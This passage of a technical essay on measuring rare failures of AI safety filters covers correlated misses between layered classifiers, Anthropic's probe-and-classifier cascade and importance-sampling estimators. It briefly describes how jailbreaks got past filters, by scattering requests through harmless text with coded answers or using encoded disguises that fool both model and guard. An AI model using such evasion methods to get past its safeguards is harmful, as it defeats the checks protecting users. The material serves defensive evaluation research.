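|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to recognise | 99,000 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 99 | 1 |
| Hard to recognise | 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 500 | 250 |
| All | 100,000 | 0.00599 | 0.0149 | 599 | 251 |

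Multiplying the averages in the last row gives a failure rate of about 0.00009, or 9 failures a day. The true rate is about 0.0025, or 251 a day, which is 28 times higher. The hard requests cause almost all the failures.

The filter's average miss rate of 1.5% counts every request equally. A tester would get that figure by collecting one harmful answer to each request, perhaps from a model without safeguards. But this model writes most of its harmful answers in response to the hard requests, so the miss rate that belongs in the product weights each query by how often it yields harm:

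E[gm] / E[g] = 251 / 599 ≈ 42%.

Published definitions can conflate this miss rate with the failure rate. *No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025) describes "residual risk" in words as the probability that the model generates harmful content and the guardrail accepts it, which is 0.25% here. But its formula gives the probability that the guardrail accepts content given that the content is harmful, which is 42%.

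Given only the two averages, the true number of failures could be anything from 0 to 599 a day, depending on which queries the filter misses. A random test set of 100 requests also has a 37% chance of containing none of the hard requests, in which case the tester's estimated rate would be 250 times too low.

### Why the covariance tends to be positive

A model that refuses a request and a filter that blocks an answer both have to recognise harmful content. A disguise that hides the content from one will often hide it from the other. In Wu and colleagues' tests, the encoded prompts that misled guard models did so whether the guard models were reading the prompt, the reasoning or the final answer.

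Filters that depend on the model's own computations share another weakness with it. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, point out that a model's safety behaviour is concentrated in its choice of the first few words of an answer. An input that disturbs this behaviour may also mislead a probe that reads the model's activations or a filter that uses its word probabilities. In their tests, a probe that separated plain harmful prompts from harmless ones well blocked none of the prompts an automated attack had optimized against one model, and 49% on a second, better-aligned model.

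Some effects work in the other direction. Disguises can make the model less competent, so the answers hardest to filter may also be less useful to an attacker. Cunningham and colleagues tested two disguises on difficult science questions, and the model's accuracy fell from 74% to 32% with one and 49% with the other. If the judge counts only useful answers as harmful, this lowers g where m is high. The large gap between the two disguises suggests that attackers could find others that reduce accuracy less.

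The covariance is also zero if m is the same for every query. One guard model in Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests seemed close to this, blocking 96% to 98% of prompts in each of three attack classes. But when they switched to another attack method, the success rate against it rose from 3% to 19%. A filter can therefore look uniformly strong because the test has too little variety.

### Adding more filters

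People usually justify several layers of protection by multiplying the layers' failure rates. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives an example equivalent to ten independent safeguards that each fail 10% of the time and all fail together once in 10 billion cases. Reliability engineers call it a common-cause failure when a single cause defeats several safeguards. If that happened to all ten in one case in 1,000, the combined failure rate would be at least 10 million times higher.

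In the example above, suppose the operator adds a second filter with the same miss rates, 1% on easy requests and 50% on hard ones. Even if the two filters' errors are independent on any given request, failures fall only from 251 a day to 125, whereas multiplying the averages would predict one failure a week. The second filter is useful, but nearly all the harmful outputs that get past the first come from hard requests, where the second also misses 50%.

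Software engineers met this problem when they tried to make programs more reliable by having separate teams write several versions. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, modelled each version as a random draw from all the programs that teams might write. Let θ(x) be the share of those programs that fail on input x. Two versions drawn independently both fail on x with probability θ(x)², so for a random input

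P(both fail) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ).

A variance is never negative, so on average the two versions fail together at least as often as independence would predict. The actual and predicted rates are equal only if every input is equally difficult. This holds even if the teams never communicated or copied each other's mistakes, because one version's failure is evidence that the input is difficult, which makes a second failure more likely.

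*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an example in which every version of a program handles 99% of inputs correctly and the remaining inputs vary in difficulty. A single version fails on 0.58% of inputs, and a pair fails together on 0.37%. If failures were independent, a pair would fail together on 0.0034%, about 110 times less often. Eckhardt and Lee calculated that, with one plausible spread of difficulty, a majority-voting system would need 17 versions to fail less than once in a billion runs, rather than the five that independence implied.

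The best-known experiment, by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million test cases. As Littlewood and colleagues recount, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. On average, systems that took a majority vote among three versions were still about ten times as reliable as single versions, though some were less reliable than the best single versions.

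The same mathematics applies to filters if θ(x) is the chance that a filter built by a given process misses harmful output x. Two companies that train similar models on similar examples can therefore expect their filters to miss many of the same outputs.

### When deliberate diversity does better

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that all the teams find the same inputs difficult. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, let the teams use different methods, A and B, each with its own difficulty function. The variance then becomes a covariance:

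P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

A covariance can be negative. If the inputs that are hard for method A are easy for method B, the two fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, applied this to finding bugs, which is closer to filtering. In their experiment, 27 students read code and 36 ran tests to look for eight planted faults in each of two railway-signalling programs. In one program, readers missed 44% of the faults on average and testers missed 49%, so independence predicts that a reader and a tester would both miss 21.7%. The rate calculated from the miss rates for each fault was 17.9%, compared with 25.3% for two readers and 32.9% for two testers. In the other program, the covariance was slightly positive, so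 a mixed pair would miss slightly more than independence predicts, but still less than two people using the same method. The experiment used few faults, and the researchers calculated the joint rates by assuming that two people's errors on any one fault are independent.

Diversity between filters does not make up for low accuracy in one of them. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* reports pairs of truth-detecting probes that were less correlated than others but made more errors together, because each probe was less accurate on its own. Littlewood and Miller's formula includes both correlation and individual accuracy, so an operator choosing a second filter needs to compare candidates on the formula's full result, not on correlation alone.

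### How much real safeguards overlap

The most direct recent measurement comes from Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, which tested safeguards that decide whether an AI agent may carry out a proposed action, such as deleting a database. The test used 560 actions that the safeguards should have blocked, four language-model judges, and a set of 174 rules that look for patterns in the text. Two results show the contrast:

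| Pair | Miss rates alone | Joint misses if independent | Observed joint misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two language models | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Rules and a language model | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

When one language model missed something, the other missed it too about half the time. Yang expresses this overlap as the number of independent layers that would have the same joint miss rate. The two language models were equivalent to 1.3 independent layers, and the rules with one language model were equivalent to 2.1. A judge from a different company added little more independence.

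A filter's accuracy alone was a poor guide to what it added. Adding rules for cloud services cut the rule set's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, counting an action referred to a human as a miss. But the added rules caught nothing that any group of three language models had missed.

These results favour combining different kinds of filter, with some reservations. The observed 1.3% is only seven actions, so its 95% interval runs from about 0.5% to 2.6%. Yang's formal tests did not establish independence. The rules also missed 53% of a separate set of actions in areas they did not target. Nobody was trying to evade the safeguards, and an attacker who knew the rules could write an action that matches none of them.

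Difficulty seems to explain much of the overlap, as Eckhardt and Lee's model predicts. Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked seven safeguards separately and compared which harmful requests got past each one. Across the pairs that did not include the guard model, 71% of the correlation disappeared once they controlled for how easily the unprotected model answered each request. In Yang's data, the share that difficulty explained ranged from 32% to 62%, depending on the measure of difficulty. An operator can estimate joint misses without knowing their cause, but the cause matters for reducing them, because replacing one language model with another will not help much if some outputs are hard for every model.

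Alotaibi and Ahmed also warn that attacking each safeguard separately does not measure how often two of them miss the same prompt, because the attacker writes a different prompt for each. Separate attacks also do not predict how the complete system performs. In every case where the data could show a difference, their attacks on complete systems succeeded more often than the separate measurements implied. The complete system also refused 83% of harmless test prompts, compared with the 60% implied by the separate measurements.

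### Anthropic's classifier cascade

Attackers got past both filters in Anthropic's earlier design by scattering a request through harmless material and having the model answer in coded language. The scattered request was not obvious enough for the query filter to detect, and the answer filter could not decode the answer without the query. Cunningham and colleagues therefore replaced the two filters with a single classifier that checks the answer together with the query, which worked better but used 50% more computation.

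To reduce the cost, they put a cheaper classifier in front of it. In the first version, a model about a third of the size screened all traffic and sent about 10% to the stronger classifier. The final version, which they described in January 2026, uses a linear probe for the first stage. The probe takes a weighted sum of the activations that the guarded model computes anyway, so it costs almost nothing to run. If its score passes a threshold at any point in the answer, a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5 examines the exchange, and the system combines their scores on a log-odds scale:

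final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

These are the costs and refusal rates of the four systems:

| System | Added computation (earlier design = 100) | Share of live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate query and answer filters | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 3.5 | 0.050% |

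The paper compares the final system's 0.05% with the 0.38% that Anthropic reported for its 2025 system. But the paper's own figure for the earlier design is 0.073%, so most of that improvement does not come from the cascade. The final system refuses slightly more traffic than the two before it, and its main advantage is that it costs less to run. None of these rates measures how many harmful answers got through.

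A cascade also combines errors differently from a stack in which any filter can block. In a stack, a harmful answer gets through only if every filter misses it, so overlapping misses let more harmful answers through. In a simple cascade, the second stage checks only what the first sends on, so a miss by either stage lets the answer through, and overlapping misses lower the total. If the first stage would miss 2% of harmful answers and the second would miss 5% if it checked them all, the cascade misses between 5% and 7%. The total is 5% when the second stage would also have missed everything the first missed, and 7% when their misses don't overlap.

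In Anthropic's final system, the stronger classifier checks an exchange only if the probe's score reaches a threshold while the model is writing. A harmful exchange that stays below the threshold never reaches the classifier, even if the harm would have been obvious to it. The probe can also cause a miss at the second stage, where its score is combined with the classifier's. If the classifier gives a 95% probability of harm and the probe gives 5%, the combined score corresponds to about 43%, which could fall below the threshold for blocking. The probe can also help the system catch a harmful exchange that the classifier alone would have passed.

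Averaging the scores helps only if the probe and the classifier make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues tested this on about 7,000 recorded jailbreak attempts. The scores of the probe and the small external classifier were less correlated than those of two external classifiers, although all three were trained on the same kind of data. The probe and classifier together also stopped more attacks than the two external classifiers together. The researchers chose the weights using the same attacks as the comparison, which favours the combinations somewhat, but equal weights did almost as well.

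This is good evidence that the probe adds something, but it does not give the joint miss rate, because the correlation across all scores can differ from the correlation among the few attacks that both filters rate as safe. The attacks were also not aimed at the probe. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, an earlier Anthropic study by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, found that two stages sometimes slightly outperformed the strong classifier alone, because the weak first stage removed some of the strong classifier's false alarms. They warned that this gain might disappear if attackers found it easier to fool the first stage.

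### Estimating joint misses from paired scores

An operator can measure overlap directly by running every filter on the same harmful outputs:

1. The operator collects harmful outputs from the deployed model, including both those the current filters blocked and those they passed, and people confirm the labels.
2. Every filter scores every output, even where an earlier filter would normally have stopped it or kept it from the later ones.
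3. The operator applies each filter's threshold and counts the outputs that all the filters miss.

Suppose two filters score 1,000 harmful outputs:

| | Filter B misses | Filter B catches | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter A misses | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Filter A catches | 30 | 920 | 950 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Each filter misses 5% of the 1,000 harmful outputs, so if their misses were independent, both filters would be expected to miss the same output 2.5 times. They both miss 20 outputs, a joint miss rate of 2% with a 95% interval of 1.2% to 3.1%. Filter B misses 40% of the outputs that filter A misses, eight times its overall miss rate. If the outputs come from a weighted audit, the operator replaces each count with the sum of the weights of the outputs counted.

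An operator who keeps the scores as well as the verdicts can recalculate the table for other thresholds, or apply a combined rule like Anthropic's. If the operator tries many settings and picks the best, they should then check that setting on fresh outputs.

The formula for two judges' shared false alarms extends to filters with different miss rates, p₁ and p₂. If ρ is the correlation between their misses, the joint miss rate is

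p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)].

The correlation ρ in the table is 0.37. This value is hard to interpret without the miss rates, because ρ cannot reach 1 unless the miss rates are equal. If one filter misses 1% of outputs and the other 20%, a correlation of only 0.2 means that the weaker filter misses everything the stronger one misses.

The operator also has to decide whether sending an output to a human reviewer counts as catching it. One of Yang's judges missed 1.4% of the bad actions if referrals counted as catches and 9.8% if they did not. Counting referrals as catches also made its errors look much less correlated with the other judges' errors.

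Sometimes the operator knows only each filter's separate miss rate for each type of harmful output. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini suggest multiplying the filters' miss rates within each type, then averaging the products by how common the types are. Suppose two filters each miss 1% of plain outputs and 41% of encoded ones, and a tenth of harmful outputs are encoded. Each filter misses 5% on average, but this calculation gives a joint miss rate of 1.7%, compared with 0.25% from multiplying the two averages. The true rate is probably higher than 1.7%, because difficulty also varies within each type.

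A moderate sample of paired scores can reveal a strong overlap, but showing that good filters are nearly independent takes a far larger one. If the two filters in the table were independent, 0.25% of harmful outputs would get past both. A sample of 1,000 harmful outputs would have only an 8% chance of containing no joint misses, and even then the upper limit on the joint miss rate would be 0.3%. The running example's model writes only 1,000 harmful answers a day among a billion queries, so collecting enough of them is itself a rare-event problem.

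## Importance sampling of rare outputs to a given query

A less safe version of a model readily writes harmful answers that the deployed model might produce once in 10,000 attempts. A developer can sample answers from the less safe version, known as the proposal, and calculate how likely the deployed model was to write each one. Importance sampling uses those probabilities to estimate how often the deployed model produces harmful answers. A weighted audit relies on the same principle, but it selects from existing outputs instead of generating new ones.

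The method deals with one query at a time, whereas a few rare inputs can dominate R.

### The estimator and its weights

For a fixed query x, let p(y) be the probability that the deployed model writes the answer y, and let h(y) be 1 if y is harmful and 0 if it is not. The chance of a harmful answer is then

g(x) = Σ p(y)h(y),

where the sum runs over every possible answer. Let q(y) be the probability that the proposal writes y. Multiplying and dividing each term by q(y) gives

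g(x) = Σ q(y) × [p(y)/q(y)] × h(y),

which is an average over answers from the proposal. The developer therefore draws N answers from the proposal, has a judge label them, and calculates

ĝ = (1/N) Σ w(yᵢ)h(yᵢ), where w(y) = p(y)/q(y).

If the proposal is 5,000 times as likely as the deployed model to write a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as 1/5,000 of a failure. The estimate is correct on average as long as the proposal can write every harmful answer that the deployed model can.

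The probability that the deployed model gives answer y, p(y), is the product of the probabilities it assigns to each token given the tokens before it. To compute p(y), the developer runs the proposal's answer through the deployed model with the same instructions and sampling settings as the live service, and records each token's probability. Outsiders usually can't do this for a commercial model.

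### How many draws it can save

For N draws and a harmful-output rate of g, naive sampling has a relative standard error of √((1 − g)/(Ng)). If g is one in 10,000, reducing this error to 10% takes about a million draws, of which about 100 will be harmful.

The best proposal would generate only harmful answers, in the same proportions as the deployed model. Every weight would equal g(x), so a single draw would give the exact rate, but the developer would already have to know g(x) to build it. A less ambitious proposal would generate harmful answers half the time, still in the right proportions. Each harmful answer would then have a weight of 2 in 10,000. The only uncertainty would be how many draws are harmful, and 100 draws would be enough for a 10% error.

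Real proposals get the proportions wrong. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the variance into one part for each problem. Their formula implies that a relative error of e takes

N = [(1 − r)/r + D/r] / e²

draws, where r is the share of the proposal's answers that are harmful. D is the chi-square divergence, a measure of how far the proposal's mix of harmful answers departs from the deployed model's. It is zero if the two mixes are identical.

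| Harmful share of the proposal's answers (r) | Mismatch (D) | Draws for a 10% error |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 100 |
| 50% | 10 | 2,100 |
| 5% | 0 | 1,900 |
| 90% | 100 | 11,100 |

The proposal in the last row fails 18 times as often as the one above it but needs almost six times as many draws. A developer who makes the proposal as harmful as possible can therefore get a worse estimate.

People can label every answer in a sample of hundreds or thousands, but labeling a million would be impractical. Human labels matter here because weighting does not remove an automated judge's false alarms. If the proposal refuses half the time and the deployed model almost always refuses, each refusal has a weight of about 2. One refusal wrongly flagged as harmful among 1,000 draws then adds about 0.002 to the estimate, about 20 times a true rate of one in 10,000.

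### Why the weights become unstable in long answers

As in a weighted audit, a few large weights can dominate the estimate. The usual measure of this is the effective sample size,

ESS = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²,

which *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) describes as a warning sign when it is small. It ranges from 1, when one draw carries all the weight, to N, when all the weights are equal. If 99 draws have a weight of 1 and the hundredth has a weight of 99, the effective sample size is about 4. For a rare event, the developer calculates it over the harmful answers, since only their weights enter the estimate.

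Longer answers make the weights more uneven because each weight is a product with one factor per token. Suppose the two models' probabilities for each token typically differ by about 10%, and the differences are independent. The effective sample size is then about 37% of the number of draws after 100 tokens, 0.7% after 500, and 0.005% after 1,000. At 1,000 tokens, 2.2 million draws would give an effective sample size of about 100.

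This is a property of the method. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) shows that accurate estimates across a broad class of quantities require a number of draws roughly equal to the chi-square divergence between the two distributions. In the 1,000-token example, that divergence is about 22,000, and it grows exponentially with the length of the answer.

One remedy is to sample only the opening of the answer from the proposal and the rest from the deployed model. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal et al., 2026) includes this among its settings. After the switch, both probabilities in the ratio come from the same model, so the weight stops changing. If the switch happens after 20 tokens, the effective sample size in the example stays at 82% of the draws, however long the answer is.

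This method suits requests that the deployed model would normally refuse, because the first few words of the answer mostly determine whether it refuses or complies. It helps less with an answer that begins harmlessly and turns harmful several paragraphs later, because by then the deployed model is generating the text.

### When the proposal misses a form of harm

An estimate that is correct on average can still be wrong in nearly every run. Suppose the deployed model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts, and that half of these answers comply openly while the other half give the same information in a story. The proposal distribution produces open compliance half the time but produces the story only once in 100,000 attempts.

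A developer who draws 1,000 answers has a 99% chance of seeing no stories. In that case, about 500 answers will comply openly, each with a weight of one in 10,000, and the estimate will be close to 5 in 100,000, half the true rate. In the other 1% of cases, a story usually appears once, with a weight of 5, and the estimate rises to about 50 times the true rate, which brings the average over all possible runs to exactly the true rate.

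The error can't be detected from a typical run. All the harmful answers have the same weight, so the effective sample size is as high as it can be, and the calculated standard error is only about 3%. But the true variance is so large that getting the error down to 10% would take 2.5 million draws, more than the million that naive sampling needs.

More sophisticated diagnostics based on the same sample have the same weakness. *The sample size required in importance sampling* (2015) proves this for a common test that stops sampling once the estimated variance is small. The sample will probably pass this test by the time it reaches a size that depends only on the chosen tolerance, however different the two distributions are.

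Even a comparison with known rates can mislead if it uses mean squared error. Yang and colleagues describe an event with a probability of about one in 10 billion for which the estimates varied widely and were systematically too low. Yet of all their events, this one showed the largest improvement over naive sampling when measured by mean squared error. Underestimates matter most for safety, but this measure limits the penalty for them because an underestimate can't be off by more than 100% of the true value, while an overestimate can be off by any amount.

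A partial safeguard is to draw a tenth of the answers from the deployed model and calculate q from the combined mixture. No weight can then exceed 10, so the method needs at most about ten times as many draws as naive sampling. But the mixture hardly helps find the missing form. In the example, it raises the chance of seeing a story in 1,000 draws from 1% to 1.4%.

A developer who has some harmful answers from the deployed model, perhaps from an audit of live traffic, can calculate their weights. If these answers included one of the stories, its form would have a weight 50,000 times that of open compliance, which would show that the proposal covers such answers badly. This check only works for forms that someone has already found.

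### Five models and 313 harmful requests

Angell and colleagues tested importance sampling on full answers to 313 requests from StrongREJECT, a benchmark of harmful requests, without jailbreaks. They first measured how much evaluators can miss by checking only one answer per request. For each of five small models, they compared the answer produced by always choosing the most likely next token with 10,000 randomly sampled answers to the same request.

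| Model | Requests with a harmful single answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Phi-4 gave at least one harmful answer to about three of the 313 requests when each was sampled once, and to about 85 when each was sampled 10,000 times. The number of samples also changes which model looks safer. Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B with few samples per request, but less safe after about 1,000.

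An automated judge produced the labels, and Angell and colleagues acknowledge that it is fallible. The column that counts a request if any of its 10,000 answers is flagged is very sensitive to false alarms. If the judge wrongly flagged 3 in 100,000 of Phi-4's refusals, at the same rate for every request, false alarms alone would bring the share of requests counted to 26%.

For the importance sampling, Angell and colleagues built less safe variants of each model by changing its internal activations as it writes. They could adjust the strength of the change, blend the variant's token probabilities with the original model's, and choose when to switch back to the original. To pick the settings, they sampled answers to a tenth of the requests under many combinations. They chose the combination most likely to produce the harmful answers they had found, weighting each answer by its probability under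 the original model. They used those settings for all the requests.

This procedure can only use harmful answers that at least one of the combinations produced. If none of them produces the story in the earlier example, the choice of settings will not take it into account. Token-by-token blending also gives little protection, because with an equal blend each token can at most double the weight, which still allows a factor of about 10³⁰ over 100 tokens.

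The estimates came close to those from 10,000 naive samples but used 10 to 20 times fewer draws. According to the paper, 500 draws were enough to estimate a rate of about one in 10,000. Angell and colleagues also tested two other kinds of misbehaviour, flattering the user and inventing facts, with 20 leading questions each. The method matched or beat naive sampling at every sample size for both.

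A saving of 10 to 20 times is useful but far below the factor of 10,000 that the idealized proposal would give at a rate of one in 10,000. Some of the requests had much higher rates, which limit the possible saving, and the real proposals did not reproduce the original model's mix of harmful answers.

The comparison also provides little evidence about the rarest failures. Angell and colleagues left out requests for which 10,000 naive samples contained nothing harmful, which excluded almost three-quarters of the requests for Phi-4. Where naive sampling found one harmful answer, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from 2.5 in a million to 560 in a million. The exclusion also distorts the comparison, because a request with a true rate of one in 100,000 has about a 10% chance of being included, and if it is, its reference rate is at least ten times too high. For one request to Phi-4, the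 importance sampling estimate was 5 in a trillion, which is too low to check by naive sampling.

A precise estimate for one wording of a request may also poorly predict the rate for other wordings. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 ordinary rewordings of each of 309 requests, with no attempt to trick the target. Rewording often changed the estimated rate by several orders of magnitude. For the request with a rate of 5 in a trillion, the highest rate among the rewordings was 1.5 in 1,000. They checked the rewordings by naive sampling on 100 requests, with 100 answers each. Phi-4 gave at least one harmful answer to 5% of the original wordings and 31% of the rewordings with the highest estimates. An operator who wants to estimate R would therefore do better to spread the draws over many wordings than to measure one precisely.

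### An independent test and a method without a proposal

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) tested Angell and colleagues' estimator against their own method in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*. On one request for disinformation, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer in 2.59% of 10,000 naive samples. With 1,024 draws, Angell and colleagues' estimator gave an average of 1.79% over five runs. On a request for hateful material, the average estimate was 2.13% and the true rate was 3.79%. On a request about illegal goods, the estimate was more than twice the true rate of 0.25%.

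For the first two requests, naive sampling with the same number of draws would have had a relative error of only 16% to 19% in a single run. But the proposals in this test produced harmful answers 2.34% and 1.88% of the time, less often than the original model, and a proposal that doesn't make failures more common cannot reduce the number of draws needed. The results are therefore weak evidence against importance sampling in general, but they show how much it depends on a well-chosen proposal.

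Liu and colleagues' own method, weighted ensemble sampling, uses only the original model:

1. The model starts many answers to the same query, all with equal weight.
2. At set points it pauses, and the developer groups the partial answers by how likely they seem to turn harmful.
3. The developer copies answers in sparsely filled groups and drops some from crowded ones, adjusting the weights so that each group's total stays the same.
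4. The model continues writing, and at the end the weights of the harmful answers add up to the estimate.

The estimate is correct on average however the developer groups the answers, though poor groups make it less precise. In the early stages, Liu and colleagues grouped answers by the model's internal activations, because a few words of text often give little sign of harm. On a story-writing task with a true rate of 1.24 in 100,000, the estimates from their best version averaged 1.25 in 100,000 over 40 runs. This version needed about half as many draws as naive sampling, a much smaller reduction than a good proposal can provide. When they grouped answers only by how harmful the text so far was scored, the method was less efficient than naive sampling.

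*Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) describes an earlier approach that also keeps a set of partial answers and favours promising ones, but learns to predict which ones are promising. On the same story task, its average estimate was 1.37 in 100,000, and one run in eight gave zero.

### Training a proposal for events as rare as one in a billion

Yang and colleagues studied much rarer events, choosing ones whose true probabilities they could calculate. In most of their tests, the event was a chosen token appearing somewhere in the next 10 to 50 tokens. The model's next-token probabilities give the chance of that token at each step, even if it never appears. Adding these up over about a million ordinary texts let them measure a probability of one in a billion to within about 1%.

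Iterative unalignment trains a copy of the model to use as the proposal. Training raises a score linked to the event, here the average log-probability of the chosen token, and penalizes departures from the original model's probabilities. The penalty increases if the effective sample size falls below a target. If the penalty is too weak, the proposal produces the event in only a few ways, but the event stays rare under too strong a penalty.

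They tested 319 events on GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2, which have about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. They required 95% of repeated estimates to be within a factor of ten of the true value, a much looser standard than a 10% error. These are some of the savings over naive sampling with GPT-2 Small:

| Event | Probability | Saving in draws | Saving in computation, including training |
|---|---|---|---|
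| One token within 50 | 1 to 10 in 100 million | 84,000 times | 949 times |
| Three tokens in order, within 10 | 1.25 in a million | 2,090 times | 35 times |
| Three tokens in any order, within 10 | 3.7 in a million | 196 times | 11 times |
| Three tokens in order, within 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 113 times | 0.42 times |
| Three tokens in order, within 10 | 2.6 in 1,000 | 12 times | 0.017 times |

For single tokens with probabilities of 1 to 10 in 100 million, the method reduced computation more than 800-fold on average at every text length and accuracy level shown. For the more common events in the last two rows, training the proposal took more computation than it saved. For three-token sequences, the method began to save computation once the probability fell to somewhere between 1 in 10,000 and 3 in 100,000.

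*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a Markov chain method that repeatedly rewrites the end of a text and uses a score to decide whether to keep each change. Yang and colleagues ran it on five single-token events with 1.38 times the computation of their own method. The Markov chain method gave reasonable estimates for the two most common events but never produced the other three, which all had probabilities below 2 in a million. Yang and colleagues' own proposal distributions produced each of the five events in 17% to 62% of draws.

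These results show that importance sampling can work at probabilities of one in a billion, but under favourable conditions. The texts were at most 50 tokens long, and the researchers knew which token to promote. No similar score exists for "harmful answer". Yang and colleagues suggest using a condition that every failure must meet, such as issuing a delete command when the failure is an agent destroying data without permission. Leaving some forms of the failure out of the score is more dangerous than favouring some harmless outputs, which only wastes draws. Training then moves the proposal away from the omitted forms, and the penalty cannot bring them back.

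### Extrapolating from a less safe variant

Logit path extrapolation, a method from 2026, does without weights. Before choosing a token, a language model gives every candidate a score called a logit, which it then converts into a probability. The method blends the logits of the original model and a less safe variant:

blended logit = α × original model's logit + (1 − α) × variant's logit.

The blend is the variant at α = 0 and the original model at α = 1. The developer measures how often blends with intermediate values of α comply with a harmful request, fits a straight line to the logarithm of the rate, and extends the line to α = 1. For example, if the rate is 10% at α = 0.6 and 1% at α = 0.7, it falls tenfold with each 0.1 increase in α, so the forecast for the original model is one in 100,000.

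One test of the method used Qwen 3 4B and requests from HarmBench. The requests that the model had not complied with in 100 attempts were divided into those it complied with at least once in 100,000 attempts and those it never complied with in that many. The method separated the two groups better than importance sampling did, and as well as naive sampling did with up to 30 times as many attempts.

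The measure of success was the probability that a request from the first group gets a higher estimate than one from the second. This depends only on the order of the estimates, so multiplying every estimate by 1,000 would not change it. Ranking is enough to decide which requests to investigate first, but estimating R requires accurate rates, and the 30-fold saving does not show that the estimated rates were accurate.

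The straight line is an observed pattern that no theory explains, and small departures from it can cause large errors over a long extrapolation. If each step beyond α = 0.7 in the example divided the rate by 20 instead of ten, the true rate would be eight times lower than the forecast. The method can also miss a form of harm that the variant never writes. The blends would mostly produce the form the variant writes most often, so the line would forecast only how often the original model writes that form.

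### Putting the filter inside the event

None of these studies included an output filter, so they estimate g(x) rather than s(x). To bring the filter in, the developer changes the definition of the event. Let a(y) be 1 if the filter passes answer y and 0 if it blocks it. An answer now counts only if it is harmful and gets through:

ŝ = (1/N) Σ w(yᵢ)h(yᵢ)a(yᵢ).

The filter can be any system that gives a verdict, including a cascade of classifiers. Dividing ŝ by ĝ gives an estimate of m(x), the filter's miss rate on this model's harmful answers to this query. The developer should not simply count the share of the proposal's harmful answers that pass, because that share is the filter's miss rate on the proposal's answers rather than the model's.

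If the model gives a harmful answer to query x with probability g(x) = 1 in 10,000, and the filter misses 5% of those answers, then the probability s(x) that a harmful answer gets through is 5 in a million. Naive sampling needs about 20 million draws to estimate s(x) with a 10% relative standard error. Suppose instead that we sample from a proposal distribution that produces harmful answers half the time, in the same relative proportions as the original model. One draw in 40 is then a harmful answer that the filter misses, and about 3,900 draws give the same relative error.

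The saving disappears if the proposal rarely writes the answers that the filter misses. A less safe variant may comply more bluntly than the original model does on the rare occasions when it complies at all, and blunt answers are probably easier to filter. Suppose the harmful answers are of two kinds:

| Kind of harmful answer | Share of the deployed model's | Share of the proposal's | Filter's miss rate |
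|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 80% | 99.99% | 1% |
| Hedged | 20% | 0.01% | 21% |

The filter's miss rate on the deployed model's harmful answers is 5%. In 4,000 draws from the proposal, half of them harmful, there is a 96% chance that no hedged answer gets past the filter. If that happens, the estimate of s(x) is about 0.8 in a million, less than a sixth of the true value. The estimate of g(x) from the same draws is typically only 20% too low, so a proposal that works well for the model alone can fail badly when the filter is included.

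A developer therefore has to choose or train the proposal for the combined event, which is harder. Methods that learn from examples need harmful answers that the filter missed, which are scarce at first. The filter's score could guide the search instead, since it falls gradually as an answer gets closer to passing. But training a proposal to lower that score may produce strange text that passes the filter but the deployed model would almost never write. Yang and colleagues warn of this problem for proposals in general. Such answers have tiny weights, so they add almost nothing to the estimate, and the ordinary misses remain unsampled.

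A less safe variant has different activations from the deployed model, so a probe like Anthropic's could score its answers differently. The developer therefore has to run each finished answer through the deployed model, which is already necessary to calculate p(y), and apply the probe there. With a streaming filter, the outcome is decided when harmful text reaches the user or the filter stops the answer. The weight needs to cover only the tokens up to that point, which makes it less variable.

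Changing the filter can also make old samples unusable. Liu and colleagues tuned proposals to an event with a probability of 4.4 in 100,000, then widened its definition until the probability was 29 in 100,000. When they reused the samples, the estimates from two proposal-based methods were 58% and 61% too low. Weighted ensemble samples, which come from the original model, gave estimates within about 2% in the versions that used internal activations and 14% in the version that did not. Raising a filter's threshold also widens the event. A proposal that covers all harmful answers can be used with any threshold, but most of its draws are answers that the filter would block.

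## Estimating how often rare inputs cause a failure

Sampling many answers to one query helps only if the answers vary. Suppose instead that a service always gives the same answer to the same query, and that 50 of its billion daily queries trigger a harmful answer that the filter misses. For those 50 queries s(x) is 1, and for all the others it is 0. R is still 5 in 100 million, but it is now the share of queries that trigger a failure. The developer has to estimate that share without knowing which queries those are. In most real services both the query and the answer vary, but researchers have mostly studied the two separately.

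### A test with known probabilities

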